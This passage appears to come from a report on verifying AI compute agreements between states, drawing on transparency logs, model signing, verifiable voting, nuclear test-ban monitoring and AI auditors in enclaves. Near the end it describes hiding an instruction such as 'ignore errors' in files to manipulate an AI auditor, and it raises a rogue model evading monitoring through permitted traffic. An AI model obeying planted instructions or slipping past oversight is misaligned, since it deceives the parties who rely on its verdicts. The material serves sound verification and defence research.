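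Auditing the logs can also compromise privacy, because a browser that asks an operator for an inclusion proof reveals which site its user has visited. agwa.name (2018) explains that Chrome instead received batches of roots that Google's servers had already checked, so its users had to trust Google. Measures to keep older apps working can weaken the system further. Google published the secret keys of two imitation logs so that apps with outdated lists would keep working, and Google Chrome warns that any certificate can pass those apps' checks without being logged.

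### Signed models and Apple's server software

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out that the same kind of log could hold any data. For AI models, the closest common practice is model signing, for which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has defined a standard format. In the first step, described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, software hashes each of a model's files and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and detect a changed file.

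Sigstore is a free signing service that confirms a developer's identity through an existing account and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way. Each log entry contains the time, a hash of what the developer signed, the signature and a certificate naming the signer, but not the model's weights.

OpenSSF also lets developers sign with their own keys, without necessarily using a public log. If no log is required, someone who steals a key could sign a doctored model and send it to a single victim without leaving a public trace. A victim who accepted only logged signatures would force the thief to leave a public record.

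NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has also adopted the signing format. The software was still labelled "alpha" in its October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*. The signatures mainly protect people who download open models. They identify the publisher but don't show how it trained the model or whether the model passed a test.

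Apple uses a public log for a running service, Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. The service's servers handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple logs the hashes of each production software release and has promised to publish the software images within 90 days so that researchers can inspect them. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attestation reports match a logged release can read it. Apple would therefore have to log a special version of the software before using it to spy on one user. Users still depend on researchers to examine the releases, and on Apple's hardware, because Apple makes both the servers and the phones.

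### A log for data centre D

Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes going beyond signatures on finished models, towards tamper-proof records about them, and sets out levels of maturity for adopting the practice. No frontier developer appears to keep a public log of its whole training process. State A could build one from four kinds of entry:

| Event | What State A would log | What it could no longer hide |
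|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Commitments to the starting weights, code and data | A later change to the declared starting point |
| Training reaches a checkpoint | A commitment to the current weights | A replaced or deleted copy |
| A test takes place | Commitments to the model, questions, program and result | A result rewritten afterwards |
| A model enters service | A commitment to the deployed weights | A deployed model with no matching test entry |

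If State A tested a model in March and retrained it in April, the state could not later claim to have tested the April weights, because the log would contain the March commitment.

State A should log each test before starting it, so that a missing result is visible. If it logged only finished tests, it could run a test ten times and enter only the best result. A date in the log shows only that a record existed by then, so State A could also invent an entire training history and enter it in one afternoon. Requiring entries at fixed intervals during training would prevent this.

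State B also can't rely on inclusion proofs alone because, as Valsorda notes, they don't show that an entry is the latest on its subject. State A could prove that the log contains a passed test from March without mentioning a failed one from May. Until better indexes are ready, which Valsorda expected before the end of 2026, State B would have to download the whole log to check for later entries.

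Even a complete log can contain invented training records, so State B would still need evidence from the machines. But the log forces State A to commit to its records before State B chooses which ones to re-run.

A log needs far less computing than a proof of the work and exposes fewer secrets than an auditor's visit, so it is a useful compromise between the two. But it establishes only what State A claimed, and by when.

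### Secrets in the timing

Google's *Transparent Logging* warns that a public log of software could reveal products before their release. Hashing the entries helps if State A first adds a secret random number to each one, as it does when it commits to its weights. Otherwise, if an entry were a score on a 1,000-question test, anyone could hash all 1,001 possible scores and find the match. State A should also keep readable secrets out of the log, because nobody can delete an entry made by mistake.

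Random numbers do not hide when entries appear or how many there are. If State A logged a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each step took five seconds, D would produce an entry about every 83 minutes. A rival could see when a training run began, notice each interruption and estimate the run's length. A burst of test entries might reveal that a new model was almost ready.

State A could reduce these leaks by collecting each day's entries in a private Merkle tree and publishing only the root. The public log would then grow by one entry a day, however active D was. State A could later show an entry to State B or a third country and prove that it belongs to the tree with the published root, so State A still could not deny or replace the entry. But outsiders could no longer monitor D's activity, so State B would have to do it alone.

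State A might want to hide the number of entries from State B too, by adding dummies until each day's tree had 1,000. State B would then have to check that none of the dummies was a real record. A random sample could easily miss a single hidden test. Opening all 1,000 would reveal any hidden test, but also how many real entries D had produced that day.

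## Elections, and whether people accept proofs they cannot check

Some voting systems publish a log of this kind, with one encrypted ballot in each entry. An election raises much the same problem as data centre D. The people who run the count may want to falsify it, and the individual votes that would expose them have to stay secret. Officials can give evidence that a count is right by publishing cryptographic proofs, checking a random sample of paper ballots or letting observers watch. They also have to convince the losing side, most of whom cannot follow the mathematics behind the proofs.

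### Encrypted ballots that anyone can add up

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that the system recorded their votes correctly, and lets anyone check that the total matches the recorded votes. Helios, a free web system that Ben Adida released in 2008, serves mainly universities and associations. ElectionGuard, a free toolkit that Microsoft released in 2019, adds similar checks to the machines in polling places.

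The voter marks a ballot and the machine encrypts it. For each candidate it encrypts a number v, which is 1 if the voter chose that candidate and 0 otherwise. The encrypted vote is a pair of numbers,

(g^r, g^v × h^r),

where g and h are public and r is a new random number for each vote. Two votes for the same candidate therefore look unrelated.

A rigged voting machine could encrypt a vote for the wrong candidate, so voters can test it. The machine first shows a fingerprint of the encrypted ballot, which commits it to that ballot. The voter then either casts the ballot or challenges it. If the voter challenges it, the machine must reveal r, the random number used in the encryption, and the voter can repeat the encryption on another device to see which candidate the ballot contains. A challenged ballot is no longer secret, so it does not count and the voter fills in a new one. Because the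 machine commits to the ballot before the voter decides, it cannot alter only the ballots that nobody will challenge. If voters challenge 1 percent of ballots at random, a machine that alters 300 has about a 95 percent chance of being challenged on at least one of them.

Every cast ballot goes on a public list, where voters can look for their own fingerprints. Anyone can then add up the votes without decrypting them, because multiplying the pairs adds the values of v. In a toy version, every result is a remainder on division by 23, g = 2 and the secret key is 3, so h = 2^3 = 8. Three voters choose 1, 0 and 1, and their random numbers are 4, 5 and 1. Their encrypted votes are (16, 4), (9, 16) and (2, 16), which multiply to (12, 12). Whoever holds the key raises the first number to the power 3, which gives 3, and divides the second number by that result. The answer is 4, or 2^2, so the candidate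 has two votes.

In a real election the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and several trustees each hold part of the key. They decrypt only the total and publish a zero-knowledge proof that they did so correctly. Each ballot also carries a proof that the vote v is 0 or 1, since otherwise a voter could encrypt 100. If enough trustees work together, they can read individual votes, but they cannot announce a false total without failing the check.

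The method still depends on enough voters making challenges and looking for their fingerprints. It also depends on an accurate list of voters, because a corrupt official could cast ballots for people who stayed at home. When people vote online, an employer or relative can stand over them, and the proofs will still be valid.

### Auditing a sample of paper

A risk-limiting audit needs paper ballots but no cryptography. After machines have counted the ballots, officials draw some at random and read them by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner. If the sample is not convincing, officials keep drawing until it is or until they have counted every ballot by hand.

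In the version known as ballot polling, the auditors keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the machines reported a win by 55 percent to 45. Each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.5), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit ends when the score reaches 1/a, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5 percent. If the race was really a tie, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, and the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows by about m²/2 per ballot, where m is the margin as a fraction of the votes. The audit therefore needs about

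2 ln(1/a) / m²

ballots. With a 5 percent risk limit, that is about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 60,000 for a margin of one point, almost regardless of how many people voted.

Officials need to check far fewer ballots if the machine kept a record of how it read each one and they can find the matching paper. Each switched vote changes the gap by two, so reversing a 10-point lead means misreading at least 5 percent of ballots. If that many were misread, comparing about 60 ballots with their records gives a 95 percent chance of finding an error, by the same formula as for re-running segments of AI work. A one-point lead requires about 600. Real audits check somewhat more to allow for ordinary mistakes.

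The audit relies on the paper ballots, so if someone stuffed the ballot boxes before the count, an accurate audit will confirm the fraudulent result. Officials also have to draw the sample unpredictably, and many roll dice in public to do so.

### What observers notice

If a gang frightens a voter away from the polling station, there is no ballot from that voter, encrypted or on paper, so the election would still pass the checks used in both of the other methods. Observers can report the gang, as well as officials who turn away members of a minority, employers who demand a photograph of the completed ballot, and a government that jailed its main opponent two months earlier.

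The presence of election observers can also change behaviour. The political scientist Susan Hyde studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers chose polling stations almost at random. In the first round, the incumbent's vote share was about six points lower at the stations they visited. Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln ran a randomised trial during voter registration in Ghana in 2008. Observers reduced irregularities at the centres they visited, but some of the irregularities moved to nearby centres.

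Observers can also miss what happens inside computers. In August 2017 several international observer missions spoke well of Kenya's presidential election. Less than a month later the country's Supreme Court annulled it, largely because of how officials had transmitted the results. The court had ordered the electoral commission to give access to its servers, but the commission did not fully comply.

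| Method | What it can establish | What it relies on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end verifiable voting | The total matches the recorded votes | Voters who check, sound proofs, an honest voter list | Intimidation, people kept from voting |
| Risk-limiting audit | The reported winner won on the paper ballots | Complete, unaltered paper and an unpredictable sample | Stuffed boxes, people kept from voting |
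| Observers | How officials and parties treated voters | Access, honest reporting, being in the right place | False counts inside machines |

### False proofs in Switzerland and a lost key

Switzerland's postal service, Swiss Post, and the Spanish company Scytl built an internet voting system that was meant to be completely verifiable. Its servers shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, then produced a proof that they had changed only the order. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that an authority could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed. The proof used commitments built from public numbers, and the authority needed to know a secret relation between those numbers, called a trapdoor. Outsiders could not confirm that nobody knew the trapdoor.

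The same researchers found a second fault in how the system replaced a verifier's random questions with a hash. *How not to prove your election outcome* explains that a cheating decryption service could turn valid votes into nonsense, which nobody would count, and the false proofs would "verify perfectly". A fuller analysis with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), reports failures in both the voter's own check and the public one.

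The soundness assumption failed. The proofs were supposed to remove the need to trust the election authority, but with these faults voters were relying on its honesty without knowing it. Several earlier audits had missed the problem, and CyberScoop quotes Lewis asking why. The three researchers could find it because Swiss rules required a public review of the system and its code. Scytl confirmed the faults, and according to Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, officials in the Australian state of New South Wales had to install an emergency patch during an election. Swiss Post suspended its system. Three Swiss cantons began using a rebuilt version in 2023.

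The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptologists, had a very different failure in 2025. Its members used Helios to elect three directors and four officers, and voting closed on 16 November, according to Daily Friend's *Human fumble foxes crypto fiends* (2025). Three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude, according to its explanation quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could decrypt the total, and the association annulled the election.

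Here everyone was honest and the cryptography worked as designed. The designers had assumed that all three trustees would keep their keys safe. If each trustee has a 2 percent chance of losing a key, the chance that the result can't be decrypted is about 6 percent when all three keys are needed, but only about 0.1 percent when any two are enough. The IACR will use the two-of-three rule in future, according to CyberMaterial's *Cryptographers void election after key loss*. Under that rule, however, two dishonest trustees could read people's votes.

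The members knew at once that they had no result and could vote again. The Swiss faults would have produced a wrong result with a valid proof, which is far worse. But a state could also cause a visible failure deliberately. If State A and State B each held half of the decryption key for embarrassing test results, State A could claim to have lost its half. The agreement would need either to provide spare key-holders or to count a lost key as a failure, as with lost records of AI work.

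### The citizen without special knowledge

Even a faultless proof raises the question of who has to understand it. In the 2005 German federal election, 39 constituencies used electronic voting machines (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2009), and two voters challenged their use. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a citizen must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count "reliably and without special expert knowledge" (*Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, headnotes). The machines did not meet this standard, but the court let the election stand because nothing suggested that they had miscounted.

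Under the German rule, expert certification is not enough, however good the experts are. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that welcomed the ruling, complained that the authorities had promoted a "culture of expertism", in which voters depended on someone else's opinion of the machines. It called the ruling a de facto ban, though the court left room for electronic voting that ordinary citizens could check. Helios would have trouble meeting this standard, because voters can find their ballot's fingerprint on a list but need software and some mathematics to check the total. In a risk-limiting audit, anyone can watch officials roll dice and read ballots, but understanding why 600 ballots are enough takes statistics. Swiss rules let any competent outsider examine the system, which protects citizens only if such outsiders do examine it and others believe them.

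Experiments suggest that many voters would not make the checks anyway. Claudia Acemyan and her colleagues at Rice University asked people to vote with Helios and two other verifiable systems. Voters successfully cast only 58 percent of the ballots, and fewer still completed the verification. At the University of Michigan, Matthew Bernhard and his colleagues held a mock election in which machines printed one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 40 percent of participants reviewed the printout, and 6.6 percent told a poll worker about an error. At that rate, 1,000 altered ballots would produce about 66 complaints, which could be enough to expose large-scale fraud, but only if officials believed them.

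More information can even reduce confidence. Asmita Dalela, Oksana Kulyk and Carsten Schürmann surveyed 105 American residents about risk-limiting audits and found that respondents felt less confident when told how many ballots the auditors had checked. Checking 600 ballots out of several million sounds careless to someone who does not know the formula. This was a small survey about imagined elections, so it is weak evidence about a real dispute.

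A full recount does not persuade everyone either. After the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's margin was so small that the state counted all its roughly five million paper ballots by hand as part of its audit. The count confirmed that Joe Biden had won. National polls in the following years still found that most Republicans doubted his victory. Counting paper by hand requires no special knowledge, so the difficulty of the method cannot explain all the disbelief. People also judge a count by whether they like its result and trust the people who announce it.

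### What the experts settled in Geneva

Governments, unlike voters, have their own experts. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor it before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first objected that experts could not solve a political problem. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes what happened after Khrushchev gave way.

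Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that reliable detection down to one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. This system was supposed to identify 90 percent of events as large as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious earthquakes a year for inspectors to visit.

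The agreement persuaded the leaders to act. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year. All three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn, and the Soviet Union and the United States did not resume for almost three years. But the number of posts was partly calculated and partly a compromise, and it was based on very little data.

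New American tests in October 1958 provided more. American officials announced in January that small explosions would be much harder to identify than the experts had thought, and in late 1959 the scientists met again. They argued about the same explosions and reached opposite conclusions. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and the Americans kept them. Each side then fitted its own formula for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

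| Formula (logarithms to base 10) | Magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion | Stronger earthquakes each year, by that side's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: M = 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 25,000 |
| Soviet, 1959: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.2 | 3,000 |
| Later data, Nevada: M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | – |
| Later data, main Soviet test site: M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | – |

The first two formulas come from Barth's account and the later ones from Richards and Zavales. For Nevada, the two sides were wrong by about the same amount in opposite directions. Explosions at the site the Soviet Union later used most produced stronger signals than even Soviet scientists had predicted, so they were easier to detect than either side believed.

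Every scientist took the position that suited his government, though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists were insincere, or that the Americans had orders to disagree with them. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them differently.

Some of the doubt was useful to people who opposed a ban. At the suggestion of the physicist Edward Teller, scientists at RAND had worked out how to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. They said this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. One of them, Albert Latter, openly opposed a ban, and the chief Soviet scientist asked why he had come to the talks. But Hans Bethe, who strongly supported arms control, defended the theory alongside Latter, and later experiments broadly confirmed it, though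 the effect was smaller than predicted.

Diplomats also saw that a dispute over verification looks more reasonable to outsiders than a dispute over what each side wants. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the argument that the United States would be in a "far better public relations position" if the talks collapsed over controls than over its demand to link a test ban to wider disarmament.

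Better data changed the American position. By 1962 seismologists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. President Kennedy called in 16 officials and asked them what Time described as sceptical questions about the new findings. His government then reduced its demand from as many as 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to 8 to 10. Khrushchev would accept only two or three, because he feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the American standard of 1963 without the Geneva network.

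### The Senate vote of 1999

In 1996 states agreed on a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, with a network of 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections. The United States signed it, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted to ratify it, short of the 67 needed, and 51 voted against. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, said that thoughtful senators had found the treaty "not verifiable", according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

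Specialists disagreed with him. A week before the vote, two societies representing about 4,000 seismologists had published a joint statement, reproduced in AIP's *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999). They expected the network's 170 seismic stations to detect every event of about magnitude 4, roughly a one-kiloton explosion, and to locate it within 1,000 square kilometres. They accepted that a state might hide a test in a cavity, but thought this credible only for countries with long experience of testing and for explosions of at most a few kilotons.

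Opponents still had a serious technical argument. Paul Robinson, who ran one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, testified that tests below one kiloton could be useful for some designs and that monitoring would probably never identify them all. Supporters replied that a country could not learn from such small tests whether an advanced two-stage weapon would work. The two sides largely agreed that very small tests could escape detection but disagreed about whether they mattered. Seismologists cannot resolve that disagreement, just as nobody can use a proof to determine whether 10^26 operations is the right limit for training.

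The timing suggests that evidence about monitoring decided few votes. The Republican senator Jon Kyl said that by 14 September, three weeks before the hearings began, 34 senators had been persuaded to vote against the treaty, enough to block it. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, written by a campaigner for the treaty, blames its defeat on partisanship, a rushed debate and President Clinton's late effort to win support. When 62 senators asked to postpone the vote, a few opponents refused. One of them, Bob Smith, saw "no conservative victory" in a delay that would let the White House claim success.

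Other objections, such as doubts about whether American weapons would stay reliable without testing, had nothing to do with detecting cheating. Senators who decided early may also have studied the question in private. But Richard Lugar, a Republican with long experience of arms control who voted no, said many senators knew little about the treaty. They had to choose between experts, and most chose the ones their party preferred.

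The monitoring network went ahead without American ratification and has made it easier for outsiders to question accusations. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a tiny seismic event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at Middlebury College, searched public seismic data and found no sign of an explosion near the test site, according to NPR (2026). The network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, its director said in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. The alleged explosion was too small for open data to settle the matter,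 but other countries did not have to take either government's word.

### Leaders and their experts

A cryptographic proof would have left the scientists of 1959 much less to argue about. Neither side could have left out inconvenient stations. If State A and State B each check a proof with their own program, the programs should give the same result, and if they don't, engineers can trace the difference to a particular step.

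But power readings and re-executed work leave margins of error, so experts have to interpret much of the other evidence about D, as they would a seismogram. State A's experts might blame a mismatch on a faulty sensor while State B's experts blame it on a hidden training run. If the states agree before seeing any data on how large a mismatch to allow, their experts at least can't choose limits that suit the result.

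Even if a proof is perfect, State B's leader has to trust the experts who say so. These experts may all have missed the same fault, as the auditors of the Swiss system did. They may also disagree in public, as experts did over the cryptography warnings of December 2026. An inspector's report is easier to understand, because any leader knows what it means when guards turn a team away at the gate. But the leader then has to trust the inspector's honesty as well as their skill.

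A leader who cannot follow the mathematics can still judge the experts. Bethe's support for the cavity theory carried more weight than Latter's because it hurt the cause Bethe favoured. State B's leader could therefore ask the agreement's strongest domestic critics to examine the proof system, and give more weight to whatever they concede. Experts who helped design and dismantle jointly built equipment can also report what they saw.

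The leader could also arrange a blind trial. An aide flips a coin for each of 20 test claims to decide whether it will be true or false. Engineers then write the claims and their proofs, trying to make the false ones pass. A checking program that only guessed would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sorting all 20 correctly. The aide needs no more mathematics than a voter who challenges a voting machine. The trial can expose a program that accepts crude forgeries, but the Swiss system could have passed it, because engineers who don't know about a trapdoor won't use it.

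No trial will convince a leader who wants to leave the agreement for other reasons. Nobody can rule out every way of cheating, so an honest sceptic and someone looking for an excuse can raise the same objection, but they are easier to tell apart when the evidence changes. Between 1960 and 1963 the American government lowered its demands as the seismic data improved, whereas some senators had made up their minds by mid-September 1999, before the hearings. State A could ask State B to put in writing, before the first quarterly report on D, which results it would accept as proof of compliance. If State B later received those results and demanded something else, it would have to explain what had changed.

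## How auditors, proofs and hardware are combined

None of the methods for checking State A's claim about data centre D meets all five requirements by itself.

| Method | Correct computation | On the right model | Nothing undeclared | A suitable test | Secrets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral auditor | Partly, by repeating tests | With access to the live system | Partly, with full access | Yes | No, the auditor sees them |
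| Mutual inspection | With jointly built equipment | With jointly built equipment | Partly, by counting chips | Partly | Partly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Only the committed model | No | No | Yes, apart from the architecture |
| Re-execution | Yes, for the work sampled | If taps record live replies | Only if the records are complete | No | Only in a sealed room |
| Attestation | If the chip is intact | If the chip is intact | Only if every machine reports | No | If the chip is intact |
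| Transparency log | No | Exposes later changes | No | No | Yes, apart from timing |

The methods also differ in what the two states must trust, what they pay and how soon they could start.

| Method | Remaining trust assumptions | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral auditor | Honest, skilled staff and a secure inspectorate | From about $300,000 an audit to several million dollars a year | In use at AI companies, but not at treaty grade |
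| Mutual inspection | Both states want it to continue, and shared devices have no hidden functions | Inspectors and new equipment | Proven for missiles, untried for AI |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Sound cryptography, a correct checking program and a truthful commitment | 50–90 times the computing of each reply proved | Works for replies, but not for large training runs |
| Re-execution | Complete records and a safe place to hold the weights | At most about the computing of the work sampled | Works for replies, harder for training |
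| Attestation | The chip maker, its keys and whoever guards the machine | About 3% of speed with tuned software, up to 39% without | On sale, but open to physical attack |
| Transparency log | Independent witnesses and an alert monitor | Very little | In use for websites and some open models |

Anyone who combines these methods has to decide what each part may see and what happens when the parts disagree.

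### A complete design

Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes one such combination in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The system should fit existing chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Cankaya assumes that each government works with all its companies against the other side, so the design includes no chip that both states have to trust.

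Network taps hash all the traffic in and out of each group of a few hundred chips. They have fixed circuits and run no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. They can't distinguish a user's question from a software update. State A stores the traffic itself.

The hashes then go to State B through State A's equipment, which converts the light signal into an electrical one and back to destroy anything hidden in the light. As in the tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, optical splitters let each state check what the other's equipment sends. The taps don't add timestamps, because the last digits could carry a secret message. Instead, each state records when the hashes arrive. State A also writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the reply to a particular request.

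Later, State B picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room at D over a link that carries data only one way. State A must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work, such as the weights, the type of chip and the batch size. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, State A fails the challenge.

The room holds at least three small clusters of computers, including one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the work separately. Fast AI chips are too complex to trust, so a much simpler device gives them the inputs but not the result that State A claimed. A rigged chip therefore can't just copy that result. The clusters then check whether the model is on an approved list and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.

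Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters agree. If no data is suspicious, the output may be only the list of hashes that State B challenged. Otherwise, it can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

| Step | What State A relies on | What State B relies on | Where people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing traffic | Its own recalculation of every hash | Taps on every link and no hidden cables | Guards and inspectors at D |
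| Handing over hashes | Its own equipment, which removes hidden signals | Its copy of what State A passed on | Inspectors who examine the splitters |
| Challenging | A link that can't carry data out | Choices that State A can't predict | Inspectors who examine the link |
| Replaying | The sealed room and its own cluster | Its own cluster | Guards, and experts who define forbidden uses |
| Disclosing | A narrow format and its own cluster's veto | Its own cluster's veto | Investigators, if the clusters disagree |

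State A takes its biggest risk in the sealed room, where State B's machines handle its weights and its customers' data. State B's cluster could even send a message by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The clusters would then disagree and release nothing, and State B would learn one bit from the missing output. The states therefore need to limit how many such faults they tolerate. The room might hold only three racks of servers, so guards could watch it much more closely than the rest of D.

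The taps can't detect work that never leaves a group of chips. As an optional second check, State B's device could request randomly chosen pieces of the data a server is supposed to hold. A server reads its own memory in roughly 0.1 microseconds but needs 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another machine, so a slow response may mean the data is stored elsewhere. State B could also erase anything hidden by filling all the memory with random numbers and checking that they are there. This would take tens of minutes for a group's fast memory and hours for its disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network.

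### Objections and replies

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several problems with the draft. One argued that exact replay requires every program and chip setting to be repeatable at once, which would slow honest work so much that developers would move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that models usually give identical responses under fixed conditions, and cited DeepSeek's fully repeatable code for running its V4 model. The critic accepted this for generating responses but not for training. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem, and suggests auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

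The objection about false alarms is harder to answer. Checking a model against an approved list is exact, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya would give much of that work to AI "inspector agents". Two readers warned that these agents would make so many mistakes that a cheat could pass off real violations as errors. Suppose the room screens 10,000 requests a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000. If State A misuses one request a day, State B will see about eleven flags a day, ten of them false. State B could investigate all eleven, which would expose more of State A's secrets, or ignore them and let the misuse continue.

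Cankaya had already recognised this problem, but the draft leaves the details of an investigation for later. Until someone works them out, the design works much better for exact questions, such as which model produced a reply, than for questions about how people used the model.

Another reader pointed out that the two states would also need to track chips, since the system can't detect a hidden data centre. E. Cankaya agreed and called this a mainly political problem outside the draft's scope. When asked about training runs that span several data centres, Cankaya proposed randomly sampling the traffic between the centres. Cankaya also expects very large sites to make such runs unnecessary, but that expectation is risky because Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run will become practical.

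In the draft, the cheaters are governments and companies that fear exposure. One reader asked about a model that misbehaves against its developer's wishes. Such a model could act through permitted traffic that replays perfectly, and the threat of ending an agreement might not deter it.

### An auditor that can forget

Unlike a human inspector, an AI model can be made to forget State A's training code after inspecting it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using a model as the trusted intermediary. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the data it may read and the answers it may give. For example, a regulator might have it search a company's code for badly protected customer data and answer only YES or NO. Afterwards the operator erases the model's working memory, for instance by switching off the power.

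Such an auditor could handle questions that nobody knows how to turn into a predicate, such as whether State A's safety case is convincing. Shumailov and colleagues accept that the auditor's guarantees are weaker than cryptography's. Part of this weakness is permanent, because questions in ordinary language often lack the exact mathematical meaning that a proof requires.

They also found that a model can be a poor substitute for a simple program. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether every line in a graph joined two points of different colours, and it was right only 35 percent of the time. It was better at writing a program to do the check. Today's models are much more capable, but there is still little reason to ask one for its judgement when the states can agree on a program.

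Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype for auditing private computer code. The code's owner first hashes every file, so it can't change one during the audit without being caught. An AI auditor, meant to run in an enclave, can then list, search and read the files. The verifier sends it questions, and a filter blocks any answer except true, false, unsure or error. Each of the four possible answers carries at most 2 bits, so a budget of 40 questions limits the leak to

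40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

This is too little to reveal a 256-bit key in one session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, so State A would need a limit on the total for the whole agreement. The number of bits is also a poor measure of an answer's value. If State B asked whether State A used a particular training method, a one-word answer could save State B months of research. Rowstron suggests the owner could approve each question in advance.

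Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. For 18 of them, the verdict based on the auditor's answers was that the code did what the paper described. The other three got a "partial" or a "no", and a human check suggested that these verdicts were right. When Rowstron paired the code with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the verdict was "no" all 21 times. Each five-question audit took 20 to 85 minutes, far less than METR's six days at OpenAI, though the task was also much simpler.

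The system was less consistent on questions of judgement. Three of the five questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 (29 percent) changed. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20 percent makes sense only if it includes all five questions.) A second AI tool with full access to the code reached a different verdict in 11 cases. In one case, the system had accepted a project as complete although its source files contained no working code.

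The experiment therefore supports using AI auditors for fairly concrete questions, but it provides little evidence about secrecy, because Rowstron only simulated the enclave and the auditor sent material to Google's Gemini 3 Pro on outside servers. Running a small model inside the enclave would avoid sending material out but would probably make the verdicts worse.

State A could also manipulate the auditor by hiding an instruction such as "ignore errors" in its files. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, but has both sides sign a chain of hashes covering everything the auditor read, which preserves evidence of the trick. But the full record is encrypted so that only State A, as the code's owner, can open it. The record would deter State A only if the agreement required State A to open it in a dispute, which would expose the secrets the audit was supposed to protect.

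Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in a real enclave with an H100. They trained the models not to repeat sensitive words, and a second model checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed secrets. Every answer took the same time to generate, since a longer wait could reveal a longer answer. They report negligible leakage. But they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to check them for leaks afterwards, so the check might have missed the same disguised leaks as the filter. They also trust the chip makers and exclude side-channel attacks, such as those that measure a chip's power use.

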